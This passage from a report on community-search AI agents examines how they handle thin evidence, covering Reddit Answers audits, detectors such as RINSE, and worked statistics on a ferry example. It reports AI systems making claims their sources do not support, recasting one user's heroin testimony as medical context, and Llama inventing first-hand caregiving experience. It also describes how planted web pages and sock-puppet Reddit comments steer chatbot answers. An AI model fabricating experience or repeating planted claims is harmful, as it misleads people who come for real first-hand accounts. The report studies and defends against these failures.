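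Goyal and colleagues also checked whether the system left a community because other communities had better matches. In a subsample of 589 questions, 79.3% had no retrieved post that was closer in meaning to the question than the original post was. They conclude that better matches do not explain the movement between communities. This comparison is weaker than it looks because a model wrote each question from its original post, so that post would naturally be the closest match.

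### How testimony becomes advice

Reddit Answers uses only some of the comments in the threads it retrieves. Goyal and colleagues compared the selected comments with others from the same threads and found that the selected ones were mostly popular and early. The median selected comment scored higher than 91% of the comments in its thread. Selected comments were posted a median of 1.2 hours after the original post, compared with 5.9 hours for the rest. Comments with a score of zero or below made up 5.1% of all comments but only 0.53% of those selected.

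When evidence is thin, this filter could remove the most important account. If one passenger writes that the crew turned her away and two others vote her down because they had no trouble, her comment has little chance of reaching the answer. Comments that moderators had marked as official had about one-hundredth the odds of being selected that other comments had. Many of these are presumably routine notices, but an official warning about dangerous advice carries the same mark.

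Style also predicted selection. A comment one standard deviation more formal than average had 49% higher odds of being selected. A comment one standard deviation above average in personal experience, as measured by words such as "I", past-tense verbs and words for feelings, had 21% lower odds. Votes explain part of both differences, since Reddit's users also favor formal comments. These associations don't prove that style affects the system's ranking, though both held up when the researchers compared only direct replies to the original post.

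The personal accounts that remain lose most of their first-person wording. In a sample of 1,000 questions, words such as "I", "me" and "my" made up 3.3% of the words in the quoted comments and 0.06% of those in Reddit Answers' text. The share was 0.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.9% for GPT-5, which answered the same questions with web search. Words that refer to the past fell from 2.7% in the comments to 0.9% in Reddit Answers' text.

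Yet hedging words rose slightly, from 4.0% to 4.7%, and words that express certainty became a little less common, so a reader who looks for overconfident language would miss what has happened. In the ferry example, "they let me on with mine" might become "folding e-bikes may be allowed". The new sentence is suitably cautious, but it leaves out that the evidence is one passenger's trip three years ago.

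The fall from 3.3% to 0.06% overstates what readers lose. A summary can accurately report testimony in the third person, as in "one passenger said he took his aboard", which a count of first-person words misses. Reddit Answers also displays quotations with links to the comments. The 0.06% figure is so low that it probably covers only the text around those quotations, in which case readers still see some of the commenters' own words. The rest can be worded so that readers recognise it as testimony, but the system has to be deliberately designed to do this.

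### Claims that the comments did not back

In the same audit, Goyal and colleagues checked directly for unsupported claims. They split answers into the smallest statements that could be judged separately. For example, advice to call the provider because a charge may be reversible and others have disputed it successfully contains three claims. They checked 2,000 claims, half from each group of communities, using GPT-4o-mini and MiniCheck, a model built to judge whether a document supports a statement.

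Each verifier checked a claim against the comments the answer quoted, then against comments it listed as sources without quoting, and finally against the eight most similar unused comments from the retrieved threads. MiniCheck found no support in any of these comments for 28.8% of claims, and GPT-4o-mini found none for 11.0%. Both found no support for 8.7% of claims, and at least one found none for 31.1%. The researchers conclude that the true rate of unsupported claims is unknown, and the gap between the verifiers is also a testing problem.

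Even the lowest of these figures would affect many answers. Suppose an answer contains ten claims, and each has an 8.7% chance of being unsupported regardless of the others. The chance that at least one is unsupported is

$$1 - (1 - 0.087)^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

Unsupported claims probably cluster in particular answers, which would lower the share of answers affected, but a reader would still meet them often.

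The test was also lenient toward Reddit Answers. A claim counted as supported even if its only backing was a comment that the answer neither quoted nor listed, so a reader who followed every link would not find that comment. The share of claims that users could not trace is therefore probably higher than the share that the verifiers rejected.

Financial answers did worst with both verifiers, at 37.5% and 13.5%. This is worrying because an invented tax rule or withdrawal limit can cost users money. The researchers do not report separate rates for large and small communities, or relate the rate to the number of relevant posts. The check therefore shows that a live community agent makes unsupported claims, but not whether thin evidence causes them.

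### Experience that nobody had

Reddit Answers turns real experience into impersonal advice, but a model can also present general knowledge as personal experience. *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (Goel, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examines this among people who care for relatives with Alzheimer's disease and related dementias.

The researchers collected posts and replies from Reddit's r/Alzheimers and from ALZConnected, a forum run by the Alzheimer's Association. They then prompted Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o-mini and MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model, to answer the same posts as a peer would. They read 1,000 of the human replies, sorted the personal stories in them into seven types, and looked for the same types in 637 of the models' replies.

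| Type of story | Share of human replies | What people wrote | What the models tended to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a way through the care system | 25.7% | How they dealt with doctors, insurers or care homes | Suggestions to contact a professional |
| Grief and getting through it | 19.3% | How they mourned someone who was still alive | Acknowledgement of grief, without a story |
| Advice from experience | 18.2% | What they had tried and whether it helped | General suggestions |
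| Shared experience | 16.0% | A similar situation in their own family | From Llama, claims to have been in one too; from the others, general sympathy |
| Easing guilt | 6.6% | Their own guilt, anger or exhaustion | Reassurance that such feelings are valid |
| Setting limits | 5.8% | How they realised that they needed help | Encouragement to rest and seek support |
| Warnings | 4.7% | A risk that they had underestimated | The name of the risk |

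The models handled reassurance best and lost the most when a story's value lay in its details. In one human reply, which the researchers paraphrase for privacy, a family thought turning off the stove would keep the mother safe, until she found another way to use it. Another carer could act on that, whereas the models' replies about danger were mostly assurances that the carer's concern was understandable.

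Some replies went further and invented personal experience. Llama wrote "I've been in similar situations" and "I've been there too". Goel and colleagues also found the phrase "many caregivers have shared with me", which implies that people have confided in the system. "Many caregivers feel this way" is a general statement, and a reader can treat it as one. GPT-4o-mini mostly used wording like this, and MedGemma's wording was even more restrained.

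The study does not show how common such inventions are in ordinary use. It gives no rate, the claims came mostly from one small model, and the prompts asked all three models to sound like peers. The researchers also did not ask carers how they read the replies. But builders do give agents friendly personas, and they have an obvious temptation to make a community agent sound like its community. If an agent with the ferry's five texts wrote "I took mine across last summer", the traveller would believe she had a second and more recent witness. An invented experience does more damage here than an invented fact, because people come to community evidence for first-hand accounts.

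### Heroin, kratom and a real comment

An answer can quote a real person accurately and still be dangerous. In October 2025, a healthcare worker was reading a thread in r/FamilyMedicine on Reddit's mobile app when it showed "Related Answers" from Reddit Answers. 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin* reported that one of them, titled "Approaches to pain management without opioids", suggested kratom, a plant extract that is illegal in some American states. The US Food and Drug Administration warns that kratom can cause liver damage, seizures and addiction. According to the worker's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'* (2025), the first post the answer cited urged people to stop their prescribed medicines and take high doses of kratom instead.

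The AI discussed heroin only when the worker asked whether it had any medical justification for pain. According to Futurism's *Reddit's AI Suggests That People Suffering Chronic Pain Try Opioids*, the reply began by stating that heroin and other strong narcotics "are sometimes used in pain management", under strict regulation. It also quoted a Reddit user's comment, "Heroin, ironically, has saved my life in those instances," and noted that the user said heroin had led to addiction too. A separate answer warned about addiction and linked to crisis services.

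The comment was real, and the reply even mentioned the addiction. A verifier that compared the quotation with its source would have passed it. The reply went wrong by using one person's testimony to answer a medical question. Somebody crediting heroin with saving their life is no evidence that doctors have a reason to prescribe it. The opening sentence made this worse by presenting the testimony in a medical context. As the healthcare worker pointed out, heroin has no accepted medical use in the United States.

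The answers' placement added to the risk. The worker warned that readers could easily mistake a suggestion beneath a family medicine thread for community-endorsed advice, and that moderators had no way to remove it. Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin* reported that moderators of other health communities had the same complaint. It also mentioned advice about fever in newborns, some of it accurate and some potentially dangerous. None of these reports identifies a patient who followed the advice, so the case is evidence of a hazard but not of actual injury.

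Reddit told 404 Media that it had updated the feature so that related answers on sensitive topics would no longer appear on post pages. It also said Reddit Answers already excluded private, quarantined and adult communities, along with some mature topics. The company's statement about the update covers only where answers appear, although Futurism described the update as stopping the system from weighing in on controversial subjects. Nothing in the statement suggests that the system would treat one person's testimony differently if a user typed the same question into the search box. The r/FamilyMedicine moderators kept a notice at the top of their community urging every user to disregard whatever Reddit Answers wrote.

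### When one page decides the answer

The person who posted the heroin comment did so in good faith, but in a data void, where little good content exists, the best match a search finds can be a joke or an advertisement. False information has no competition in a data void, although the void does not create it.

Google's 2024 account of its AI summaries discussed an odd query, "How many rocks should I eat?", which practically nobody had asked before screenshots of the answer spread. Google has since changed its summaries, but in February 2025 its AI Overview presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees that power computers (Shao, 2025, *New sources of inaccuracy?*).

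A BBC journalist, Thomas Germain, then showed how easily one person can exploit a void. He published a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, put himself first and cited a nonexistent South Dakota championship. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app, its AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, according to his 2026 article, which the Namibian Sun reprinted. Anthropic's Claude was not fooled, and the other chatbots sometimes noted that the page might be a joke. Germain told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that his site doesn't get much traffic. But Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* observed that search interest in the topic was a flat line, so nothing else competed with his page.

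Companies have a stronger motive than journalists to plant comments. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reported that sellers of peptides, which some people take hoping to improve their health or fitness, had been spamming Reddit's biohackers community to influence what AI systems recommend. A month later, Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) described Reddit's attempt to remove such material automatically. It also reported that Reddit is among the sources AI chatbots cite most often, according to the company's executives and outside studies. But when Goyal and colleagues put advice questions to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, only 18 of 4,932 citations led to Reddit. An agent that searches only community posts is more exposed to manipulation than either model, since it has no official pages to weigh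 against a planted comment.

Votes may offer little protection against planted comments on subjects that few people discuss. Reddit Answers favours comments that score highly relative to others in the same thread, and in a thread with four replies, a couple of votes can put a comment at the top. A seller could supply those votes with two spare accounts. Goyal and colleagues did not look for planted comments, so this is an inference from how the system selects comments.

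Researchers disagree about how much of the trouble with data voids is deliberate. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of websites linked to the Kremlin, in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. It argued that Russia was "grooming" language models by flooding the web with falsehoods. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested that explanation. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 5% of the 416 answers endorsed a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site.

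All 34 answers that cited Pravda sites came from narrow questions about details that mainstream news had not covered. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers reason that if grooming had worked generally, the citations should have appeared across all types of question. They conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda sites because they had little else to retrieve.

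This is good evidence against a general corruption of the models, but weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation, because a propagandist who publishes the only pages on an obscure claim would produce the same pattern. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes data voids as a possible target for hostile states, and Lawfare attributes some chatbot failures to direct attempts to corrupt them. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create voids on purpose. They also used few questions and ran them all on one day in April 2025, so their percentages are a weak guide to current systems. Under both explanations, the danger is mostly in specific questions on poorly covered subjects, which a community agent receives every day.

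### What links and fluent summaries do to trust

Whether these failures mislead people depends on how readers judge an answer, and the evidence on that is much patchier. The finding closest to community agents comes from 2026 research by Govers and colleagues, cited by Goyal and colleagues. AI summaries of social media discussions changed people's beliefs about what the majority thought and how balanced the discussion was. This effect is serious when a summary is based on a handful of posts. Alister and colleagues found that readers have trouble telling independent agreement from repetition even when they can see the posts themselves. A summary removes most of the clues that would help them tell the difference.

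The form of an answer also seems to matter. Shao cites a 2024 study by Anderl and colleagues in which people judged information from ChatGPT as more credible when it came as a conversation. But Shao says the broader idea that false answers persuade because they are fluent and sound authoritative still needs testing. Shao adds that the effect of small disclaimers such as "AI may make mistakes" is unknown, and that studies of labels disclosing AI authorship have had mixed results. Goel and colleagues, however, cite research in which people found AI-written sympathy convincing until they learned where it came from.

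Much less is known about whether links make users trust an answer more, because the audits measured only what systems cited. They do show that the presence of a citation is a poor indicator of good support. Only about 0.2% of Reddit Answers' responses listed sources without quoting any of them, so almost every answer displayed quotations, including answers with claims that neither verifier could trace. A reader who takes quotations as a sign that the whole answer is grounded will therefore be wrong fairly often.

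Following the links would catch only some errors. Readers who checked every linked comment would notice a claim that appears in none of them. They would not have caught the heroin answer, because its link led to a real post that praised heroin. The Pravda citations posed a similar problem. Of the 30 answers that cited those sites without endorsing the false claim, about a third presented them as one side of "conflicting reports". Alyukov and colleagues worry that listing such a site without a warning gives it undue legitimacy, though they did not test readers' reactions. Readers also can't tell from a link how many people would have disagreed with the linked source, or whether anyone else has written on the subject.

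### Who is most exposed

No study here compares the harm to different groups of users, so any ranking has to be inferred from where the failures occur. The failures are concentrated in questions that few people ask. Google's worst answers in 2024 came from uncommon queries, Germain chose a topic with no search traffic, and the Pravda sites surfaced for details that other outlets had ignored. Errors on such questions are also less likely to be noticed. Someone who gets a bad answer about a popular phone will soon find other owners who know better, and the agent's developer has probably tested that question already.

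This affects people with rare conditions most. They may have gone online because they know nobody else with the diagnosis, so they can't easily compare an answer with other experiences, and one vivid account can look like the normal course of the disease. Goyal and colleagues found that Reddit Answers was much more likely to retrieve a post that stood out as the closest match in its community, with each standard deviation of advantage roughly doubling the odds. A single detailed post about a rare condition may therefore reach the person who needs it. But the system also favoured posts with more votes, and an account of a rare condition is unlikely to get many. Even when the system finds the post, it may rewrite that patient's experience as general advice.

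When people ask about small places, the most likely problem is that the answer describes somewhere else. The closest evidence is indirect, because it comes from the New Zealand, Australian and British communities in the audit, which have far more posts than a village or a single ferry route would. Such answers are harmful because tenancy law, bus passes and boarding policies differ from place to place. The person asking may also be the least able to notice the mistake, since someone about to move to a town has more need to ask than a resident, who would recognise advice meant for another town.

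The first people to write about a new product may be the people who sell it. Buyers need weeks or months to find out whether a kettle leaks or a supplement does anything, but a company can post under many names on the day of the launch. An agent that searches in the first week may retrieve five recent, enthusiastic comments directly about the product, all from accounts run by the same marketing department.

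## Judging whether the retrieved posts are enough

The marketing department's five launch-week comments would pass most automatic checks. No single check catches every kind of thin evidence, so an engineer needs several. The search system's own scores normally come first because they require no extra computation. A small model can then compare the posts with the question. Failed searches and a count of independent accounts reveal some of what those two checks miss.

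### Similarity cut-offs

The simplest check discards every passage whose similarity to the query falls below a fixed value. If nothing is left, the system treats the question as unanswered. *The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) names LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular toolkits for building such systems, as software that works this way.

Suppose the traveller's five texts have similarity scores of 0.86, 0.85, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.78 (invented for this example) and the cut-off is 0.75, so all five pass. If the passenger with the folding e-bike had never posted, his account and the comment repeating it would be missing, but the post about another company and the two about ordinary bicycles would still pass. The system would have three apparently good sources for a question nobody had answered. Raising the cut-off to 0.82 would remove those three, but it might also remove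 a reply such as "Yes, they let me on with mine", which mentions neither a bike nor a ferry.

Holdcroft and colleagues tested 11 search systems on 28 datasets to measure how well the top score predicts whether a search has found at least one relevant document. Their measure is the probability that a successful search has a higher top score than a failed one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On four datasets where matching the meaning is mostly enough, the better systems reached about 0.75. On 12 datasets whose questions require reasoning, every system scored between 0.520 and 0.611. Community questions often specify conditions, such as a particular ferry, kind of bike and year, and a post can match the subject without meeting any of them.

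The differences between scores are more useful than the size of the scores. Holdcroft and colleagues had a language model answer 1,384 of the reasoning questions using the top five documents from each search system, and it got 63.5% right. Accuracy was 65.8% on the tenth of questions with the highest top scores, and 74.1% on the tenth with the largest gap between the first and twenty-fifth scores.

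That gap may work less well on community posts. It is large when one document stands out, which suits questions with a single correct source. If fifty passengers had written about folding e-bikes on this ferry, the top 25 scores might all be high and close together, and the search would look like a failure even though the question was well covered. A single planted comment could stand out enough to make a failed search look successful.

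Builders can combine several such signals. *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) did this for questions that need more than one passage. It fed up to nine features, including score gaps and question length, into a logistic regression that predicts whether the search has found everything needed. On one dataset, searches failed for 39.5% of all questions, but for only 20.6% of the half predicted most likely to succeed. No single feature was best in all five test conditions. A cut-off chosen to meet a target error rate on half the data also missed that target on the other half in 56% to 67% of random splits. A safer method accepts a cut-off only if a statistical upper bound on its error rate meets the target, though the system then answers fewer questions.

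Even a well-chosen cut-off mostly removes passages that do little harm. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), models correctly refused to answer 95.0% of the time when the passages were random, but only 73.8% to 76.8% of the time when a good search method had picked passages that were on topic but lacked the answer. The posts about ordinary bicycles are also on topic but lack the answer, so the agent has to read them to rule them out.

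### Detectors that read only the question and the posts

Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, told 12 openly available models with between 135 million and 32 billion parameters to decline when their passages lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence, and some refused more than a quarter of those with sufficient evidence.

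Chen and colleagues therefore built a separate detector, RINSE, which runs before the model writes anything. It combines three scores:

- Coverage: RINSE cuts the question into short overlapping pieces and finds the best match for each among the passages. A piece containing "folding e-bikes" would match the posts about ordinary bicycles poorly, even if the ferry's name matched them well.
- A candidate answer: a small model trained to find answers in text compares its best candidate phrase with the option that the passage contains no answer.
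- A joint reading: a language model with 1.5 billion parameters processes the question with the five most relevant passages. RINSE takes the model's internal activations and measures how far they point in the direction that separated sufficient from insufficient evidence in training examples.

The third score is meant to catch answers spread over several passages. RINSE adjusts each score for the number of passages, because larger sets tend to score higher, then puts the three on a common scale and adds them:

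$$s(q,E) = \sum_{r} \frac{h_r(q,E) - c_r(|E|) - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}.$$

Here $h_r$ is the raw score from reader $r$ for question $q$ and evidence $E$, $c_r(|E|)$ is the adjustment for the number of passages, and $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the adjusted scores in the training data. The whole calculation typically takes 36.5 milliseconds on one data-centre graphics processor.

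*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) detects unanswerable questions from a model's activations alone, using a direction associated with such questions. Either method needs a model whose activations the builder can read, which rules out most models available only through a company's interface. RINSE uses its own small model, so it doesn't need access to the answering model's activations.

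Chen and colleagues tested detectors on pairs of closely matched cases, one with sufficient evidence and one without. If the question is when the director of *Parasite* was born, the sufficient evidence includes the director's name, Bong Joon-ho, and his year of birth. The researchers can make it insufficient by deleting the passage with the year, replacing it with one about the film's awards, or asking where he was born instead. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the detector gives the sufficient case the higher score, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, so a score of 0.773 means that the detector ranks about 77 of 100 pairs correctly. Its accuracy on single questions may differ, because that also depends on where the builder sets the cut-off.

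### A test built on fabricated news

Real news is a poor test of whether a model uses its evidence, because newer models may have learned the answers in training. *NeoQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using news invented by GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrote 15 timelines of ten events each, with fictional people, companies and places that the researchers checked against Wikipedia. To keep the plots from following real events, it proposed several incompatible continuations after each event, and the software picked one at random.

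GPT-4o then wrote 1,800 articles about these events, along with questions based on particular sentences in the event outlines. The researchers therefore knew which articles contained each necessary fact and could remove those articles. They discarded 42.5% of the answerable questions because GPT-4o could not answer them from the sentences that were supposed to be enough. In a sample of 350 cases, the majority view of three human annotators matched the reference answer 94% of the time.

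Chen and colleagues used NeoQA cases with one to 120 passages. The table compares the results with those on SQuAD 2.0, for which people wrote unanswerable questions to resemble answerable ones. The last column shows the average result across the study's six datasets.

| Detector | What it uses | NeoQA | SQuAD 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RINSE | Question and passages | 0.773 | 0.684 | 0.837 |
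| GPT-6 Luna, asked whether the context is sufficient | Question and passages | 0.676 | 0.799 | 0.784 |
| Self-RAG's relevance model | Question and passages | 0.644 | 0.752 | 0.746 |
| Small model, asked yes or no | Question and passages | 0.500 | 0.720 | 0.664 |
| Small model's confidence that its answer is true | Generated answer | 0.520 | 0.670 | 0.635 |
| Whether a passage supports the answer | Generated answer | 0.517 | 0.699 | 0.647 |
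| Whether repeated answers agree | Generated answer | 0.505 | 0.593 | 0.562 |
| Lowest word probability in the answer | Generated answer | 0.503 | 0.586 | 0.581 |

The four methods that use a generated answer scored between 0.503 and 0.520 on NeoQA, barely above chance. Three of them measure the model's confidence in some form, and Chen and colleagues explain that this confidence stayed high after the necessary fact was removed. The remaining articles still contained plausible names and dates, so the model could give one of those as its answer with the same confidence. The fourth method checks whether a passage supports the answer, and a wrong date copied from a real passage can look supported. RINSE's search for candidate answers scored only 0.508 on NeoQA, which fits this explanation. RINSE's coverage score alone reached 0.799, higher than the full combination.

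Generating an answer is probably not the only cause. The small model also scored 0.500 on NeoQA when asked for a plain yes or no, without writing an answer. The same model produced the answers for the other four methods, so part of the failure may come from a small model's difficulty with dozens of articles. A stronger model's answers might have been more informative.

RINSE's score of 0.773 also has a weakness. It was 0.673 before the researchers improved the adjustment for large sets and changed how they trained the joint reading. Among pairs with equal numbers of supporting passages, RINSE scored 0.644. Even there, a detector could gain something from size alone, because the sufficient set had fewer passages in total in all but one of the 832 pairs.

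The SQuAD column may matter more for a community agent, because a question that resembles an answered one can mislead it, as with the posts about ordinary bicycles. RINSE had its lowest score on SQuAD, below GPT-6 Luna, Self-RAG and even the small model asked for a yes or no. On sets of five passages returned by real search systems, RINSE averaged 0.813 and GPT-6 Luna 0.800. None of these datasets consists of forum posts, which contain slang and replies such as "same here".

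When Chen and colleagues put RINSE in front of the 12 answering models, the share of cases with insufficient evidence that got an answer fell from 63.6% to 51.1%. The share of cases with sufficient evidence that got one also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%. RINSE therefore prevented some unsupported answers, but more than half of the cases with insufficient evidence still got one, and more answers were withheld needlessly.

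Detectors of this kind also judge only whether the text contains an answer, so they can accept an old post or a planted one.

### When a search finds nothing

A detector can judge only the posts that the search returns, but a search that finds nothing may also be informative. Embedding search rarely returns nothing, but keyword search can. It uses an index of which passages contain each word, so a query such as "folding AND (e-bike OR ebike)" returns only passages that meet the condition, and nothing if none do.

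Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic RAG*, built LogicalRAG, an agent whose model writes queries that can require words, offer alternatives, exclude terms or ask for an exact phrase. The index finds the passages that match, and a standard keyword formula then ranks them. For comparison, the researchers ran the same model and search procedure with a hybrid tool that combines keyword and embedding search and takes queries in ordinary language.

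The test of what happens when the answer is missing used 400 questions from each of three datasets, with the passages that supported the correct answers removed. The figures compare the two search tools on these questions.

| Dataset | Refused: hybrid | Refused: LogicalRAG | Wrong answer: hybrid | Wrong answer: LogicalRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 91.3% | 94.3% | 5.0% | 2.8% |
| HotpotQA | 66.0% | 73.3% | 16.0% | 11.0% |
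| MuSiQue | 72.8% | 80.8% | 17.5% | 11.0% |
| Average | 76.7% | 82.8% | 12.8% | 8.3% |

The remaining answers, 10.5% with the hybrid tool and 9.0% with LogicalRAG, were correct even though the supporting passages were gone. Zeng and colleagues count these separately from hallucinations. A community agent that gave such answers would still be making unsupported claims, unless another passage contained the answer.

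The researchers attribute the improvement to failed searches being easier to interpret. If several exact queries return nothing, the model can clearly see that the evidence may be missing, whereas the hybrid tool keeps returning related passages. They did not test this explanation separately, and LogicalRAG may also refuse to answer more often because it finds less. On the smaller collections, where nothing had been removed, its average accuracy was 78.4%, compared with 80.7% for the hybrid tool. On a much larger collection, the two were equally accurate.

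*Beyond Top-K* (2026) found a similar contrast on a very small scale. Its test included five questions that the document did not answer. A system using embedding search answered four of them anyway, while one using literal text search answered none.

Exact search can miss relevant forum posts. The query above, for example, would miss a post about "my Brompton electric". An empty result is useful evidence only if the agent has tried the words that passengers use, including brand names, abbreviations and common misspellings.

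### Not found yet, or not there

The agent also has to decide how much several failed searches prove. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give a formula for a similar problem, in which an agent looks for a missing detail in old records before interrupting a person. Let $p$ be the probability, before any search, that the collection contains the answer, and $\alpha$ the probability that one search finds it if it is there. By Bayes' rule, after $k$ failed searches the probability that it is there is

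$$P(\text{there} \mid k \text{ failures}) = \frac{p(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p(1-\alpha)^k}.$$

The chance that the next search succeeds is $\alpha$ times this value. Suppose the traveller's agent initially estimates an even chance that somebody has posted the answer ($p = 0.5$), and then three searches fail.

| Chance that one search finds an existing post | Chance that the post exists after three failures | Chance that a fourth search succeeds |
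|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 6% |
| 20% | 34% | 7% |

The agent has about the same reason to stop in both cases, because a fourth search would probably fail. But with the weaker search, there is still a one in three chance that the post exists. If the agent treats a good reason to stop searching as proof that nobody has posted an answer, it will report an absence it hasn't established.

Wang and colleagues assume that the agent knows both probabilities. A builder could estimate $\alpha$ by taking questions whose answers are known to be in the collection and counting how often a single search finds them. The estimate should come from communities similar in size to the one being searched, since Reddit Answers retrieved less consistent sets of posts for small communities.

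The formula also assumes that searches are independent, but reworded queries often aren't. Zeng and colleagues point out that a slightly changed query has nearly the same embedding as the original, so it returns many of the same passages. The ferry agent's three extra searches returned the same five texts, so they added little to the first. A keyword query with brand names, or a search restricted to a cycling community, would be a better second attempt.

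Agents also overlook documents that their searches find. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) gave agents 540 questions that each required finding a particular paper. With one search method, agents failed on 61.7% of the questions without the paper appearing in the results. With keyword search, that figure fell to 11.9%, but on another 51.3% of the questions the paper appeared and the agent failed without trying to open it. A builder who wants to treat failed searches as evidence should therefore record which posts the agent opened as well as which queries it tried.

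The model's own reaction to a failed search is a poor substitute for such records. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) blocked every document that supported the correct answer and let agents search as usual. Every model then scored lower than it had without searching, which suggests that the unhelpful results drew models away from correct answers they already had. Declining to answer would also have lost those points, and may be right for a community agent, but *LiveBrowseComp* attributes the drop to misleading results.

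### Counting witnesses instead of texts

Once the agent has relevant posts, it needs to count how many separate experiences they describe. Merging copies with their originals reduces the ferry's two texts about folding e-bikes to one account.

Accounts can also overlap without being copies. Two passengers on the same crossing each have their own experience, but they met the same crew on the same day. A standard formula for averaging correlated observations gives the number of independent accounts that would carry the same information as $n$ posts:

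$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between any two posts. The posts each count in full when $r = 0$ and together count as one post when $r = 1$. For five posts with $r = 0.5$, the result is $5/(1 + 4 \times 0.5) = 5/3$, or about 1.7.

| Number of posts | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.1$ | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1 |
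| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1 |

More posts help very little when they are strongly correlated. If the correlation between posts is $r$, the effective number of independent posts can never exceed $1/r$. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand posts provide less evidence than two independent ones, so an agent that reports "100 users agree" could have only about as much evidence as two independent users would provide.

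Nobody knows $r$ for a given set of posts, and five posts are too few to estimate it. The formula also assumes that every pair is equally related. An agent can best use it by trying a low and a high value of $r$ to see how much a conclusion depends on the posts being independent. If five posts would justify an answer only when $r$ is close to zero, the agent should regard the evidence as thin. The marketing department's comments are the hardest case, because their true correlation is close to one but the different usernames make them look independent. Similar wording, new accounts and posts made within hours of each other are reasons to assume a high value.

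The agent should also look for accounts that contradict the ones it found. *When Does Evidence-Graph Structure Predict Answer Correctness?* (2026) points out that high search scores do not show whether the selected evidence is contested, and proposes checking whether facts connected to that evidence support a different answer. In the ferry example, a simpler check would be to search for "refused", "turned away" and "not allowed" after finding the passenger's report of success.

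### What silence is worth

Agents sometimes have to interpret what people did not report. Suppose 12 passengers describe taking a folding e-bike on the ferry and none mentions a problem. If the true rate of problems is $p$ and the passengers are a random sample, the chance that all 12 avoid one is $(1-p)^{12}$. The highest rate still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes that chance equal to 5%:

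$$(1-p)^{12} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.22.$$

A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. When none of $n$ people reports an event, the upper limit on its rate is about $3/n$, which is 25% for 12 people. The shortcut becomes more accurate as $n$ grows and works well when $n$ is above about 30. Even 12 trouble-free accounts are consistent with a problem that affects more than one passenger in five, so an agent can accurately say that these accounts report no problems, but not that problems are rare.

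Only people who would have mentioned a problem should count toward the 12. Posts about the breakfast from passengers who had no bike don't show how staff treat e-bikes, however many there are.

The calculation also requires a random sample, and the people who post are not a random sample. Hu, Zhang and Pavlou (2009), in *Overcoming the J-shaped Distribution of Product Reviews*, describe two ways reviewers differ from the public. People who expect to like a product are more likely to buy it, so those with doubts rarely become reviewers. Among buyers, those with very good or very bad experiences are more likely to write reviews than those with moderate ones. Posts about the ferry have a similar problem, because anyone who phoned the company and heard that e-bikes were forbidden would have stayed at home and had no crossing to describe.

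Suppose staff turn away 30% of passengers with folding e-bikes. In a random sample of 12 of these passengers, the chance of no complaints would be $0.7^{12}$, or about 1.4%. If those turned away are only a third as likely to post as the others, they write 12.5% of the posts, and the chance of 12 posts without a complaint rises to $0.875^{12}$, or about 20%. If anger makes them three times as likely to post, the chance falls to almost zero. A lack of complaints can therefore be weak or strong evidence against such refusals, and the agent usually can't tell which.

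The search is also selective, since Reddit Answers rarely used comments that other users had voted down. A missing topic in the retrieved posts is therefore weaker evidence than if nobody in the community had mentioned it.

### The ferry question, part by part

These checks give different results for different parts of the traveller's question. All five texts pass the similarity cut-off. A good detector should reject the posts about ordinary bicycles and the other company as answers about e-bikes, but it could still accept the passenger's old account.

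| Part of the question | Relevant texts | Independent accounts | Is the evidence enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has anyone taken a folding e-bike on this ferry? | The passenger's post and the comment repeating it | 1 | Yes, for one trip three years ago |
| Does the company allow them now? | The same two | 1, possibly out of date | No |
| How often do staff turn them away? | The same two | 1 | No. One success leaves an upper limit of 95% |
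| Are there rules about batteries or charging? | None | 0 | No |
| Where do bikes go, and how do passengers book? | The two posts about ordinary bicycles | At most 2 | Perhaps, if the same arrangements apply to e-bikes |

The 95% in the third row comes from the same calculation with $n = 1$ ($1 - 0.05 = 0.95$), which assumes that this was a random passenger. The post about the other company's ferry doesn't count toward any row.

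## Choosing between a full answer, a partial answer, a general answer and none

The five texts cover only some parts of the traveller's question, so neither a plain yes nor a refusal suits all of it. An agent can choose from at least seven responses and give different ones to different parts of a question.

| Response | When it fits | In the ferry case |
|---|---|---|
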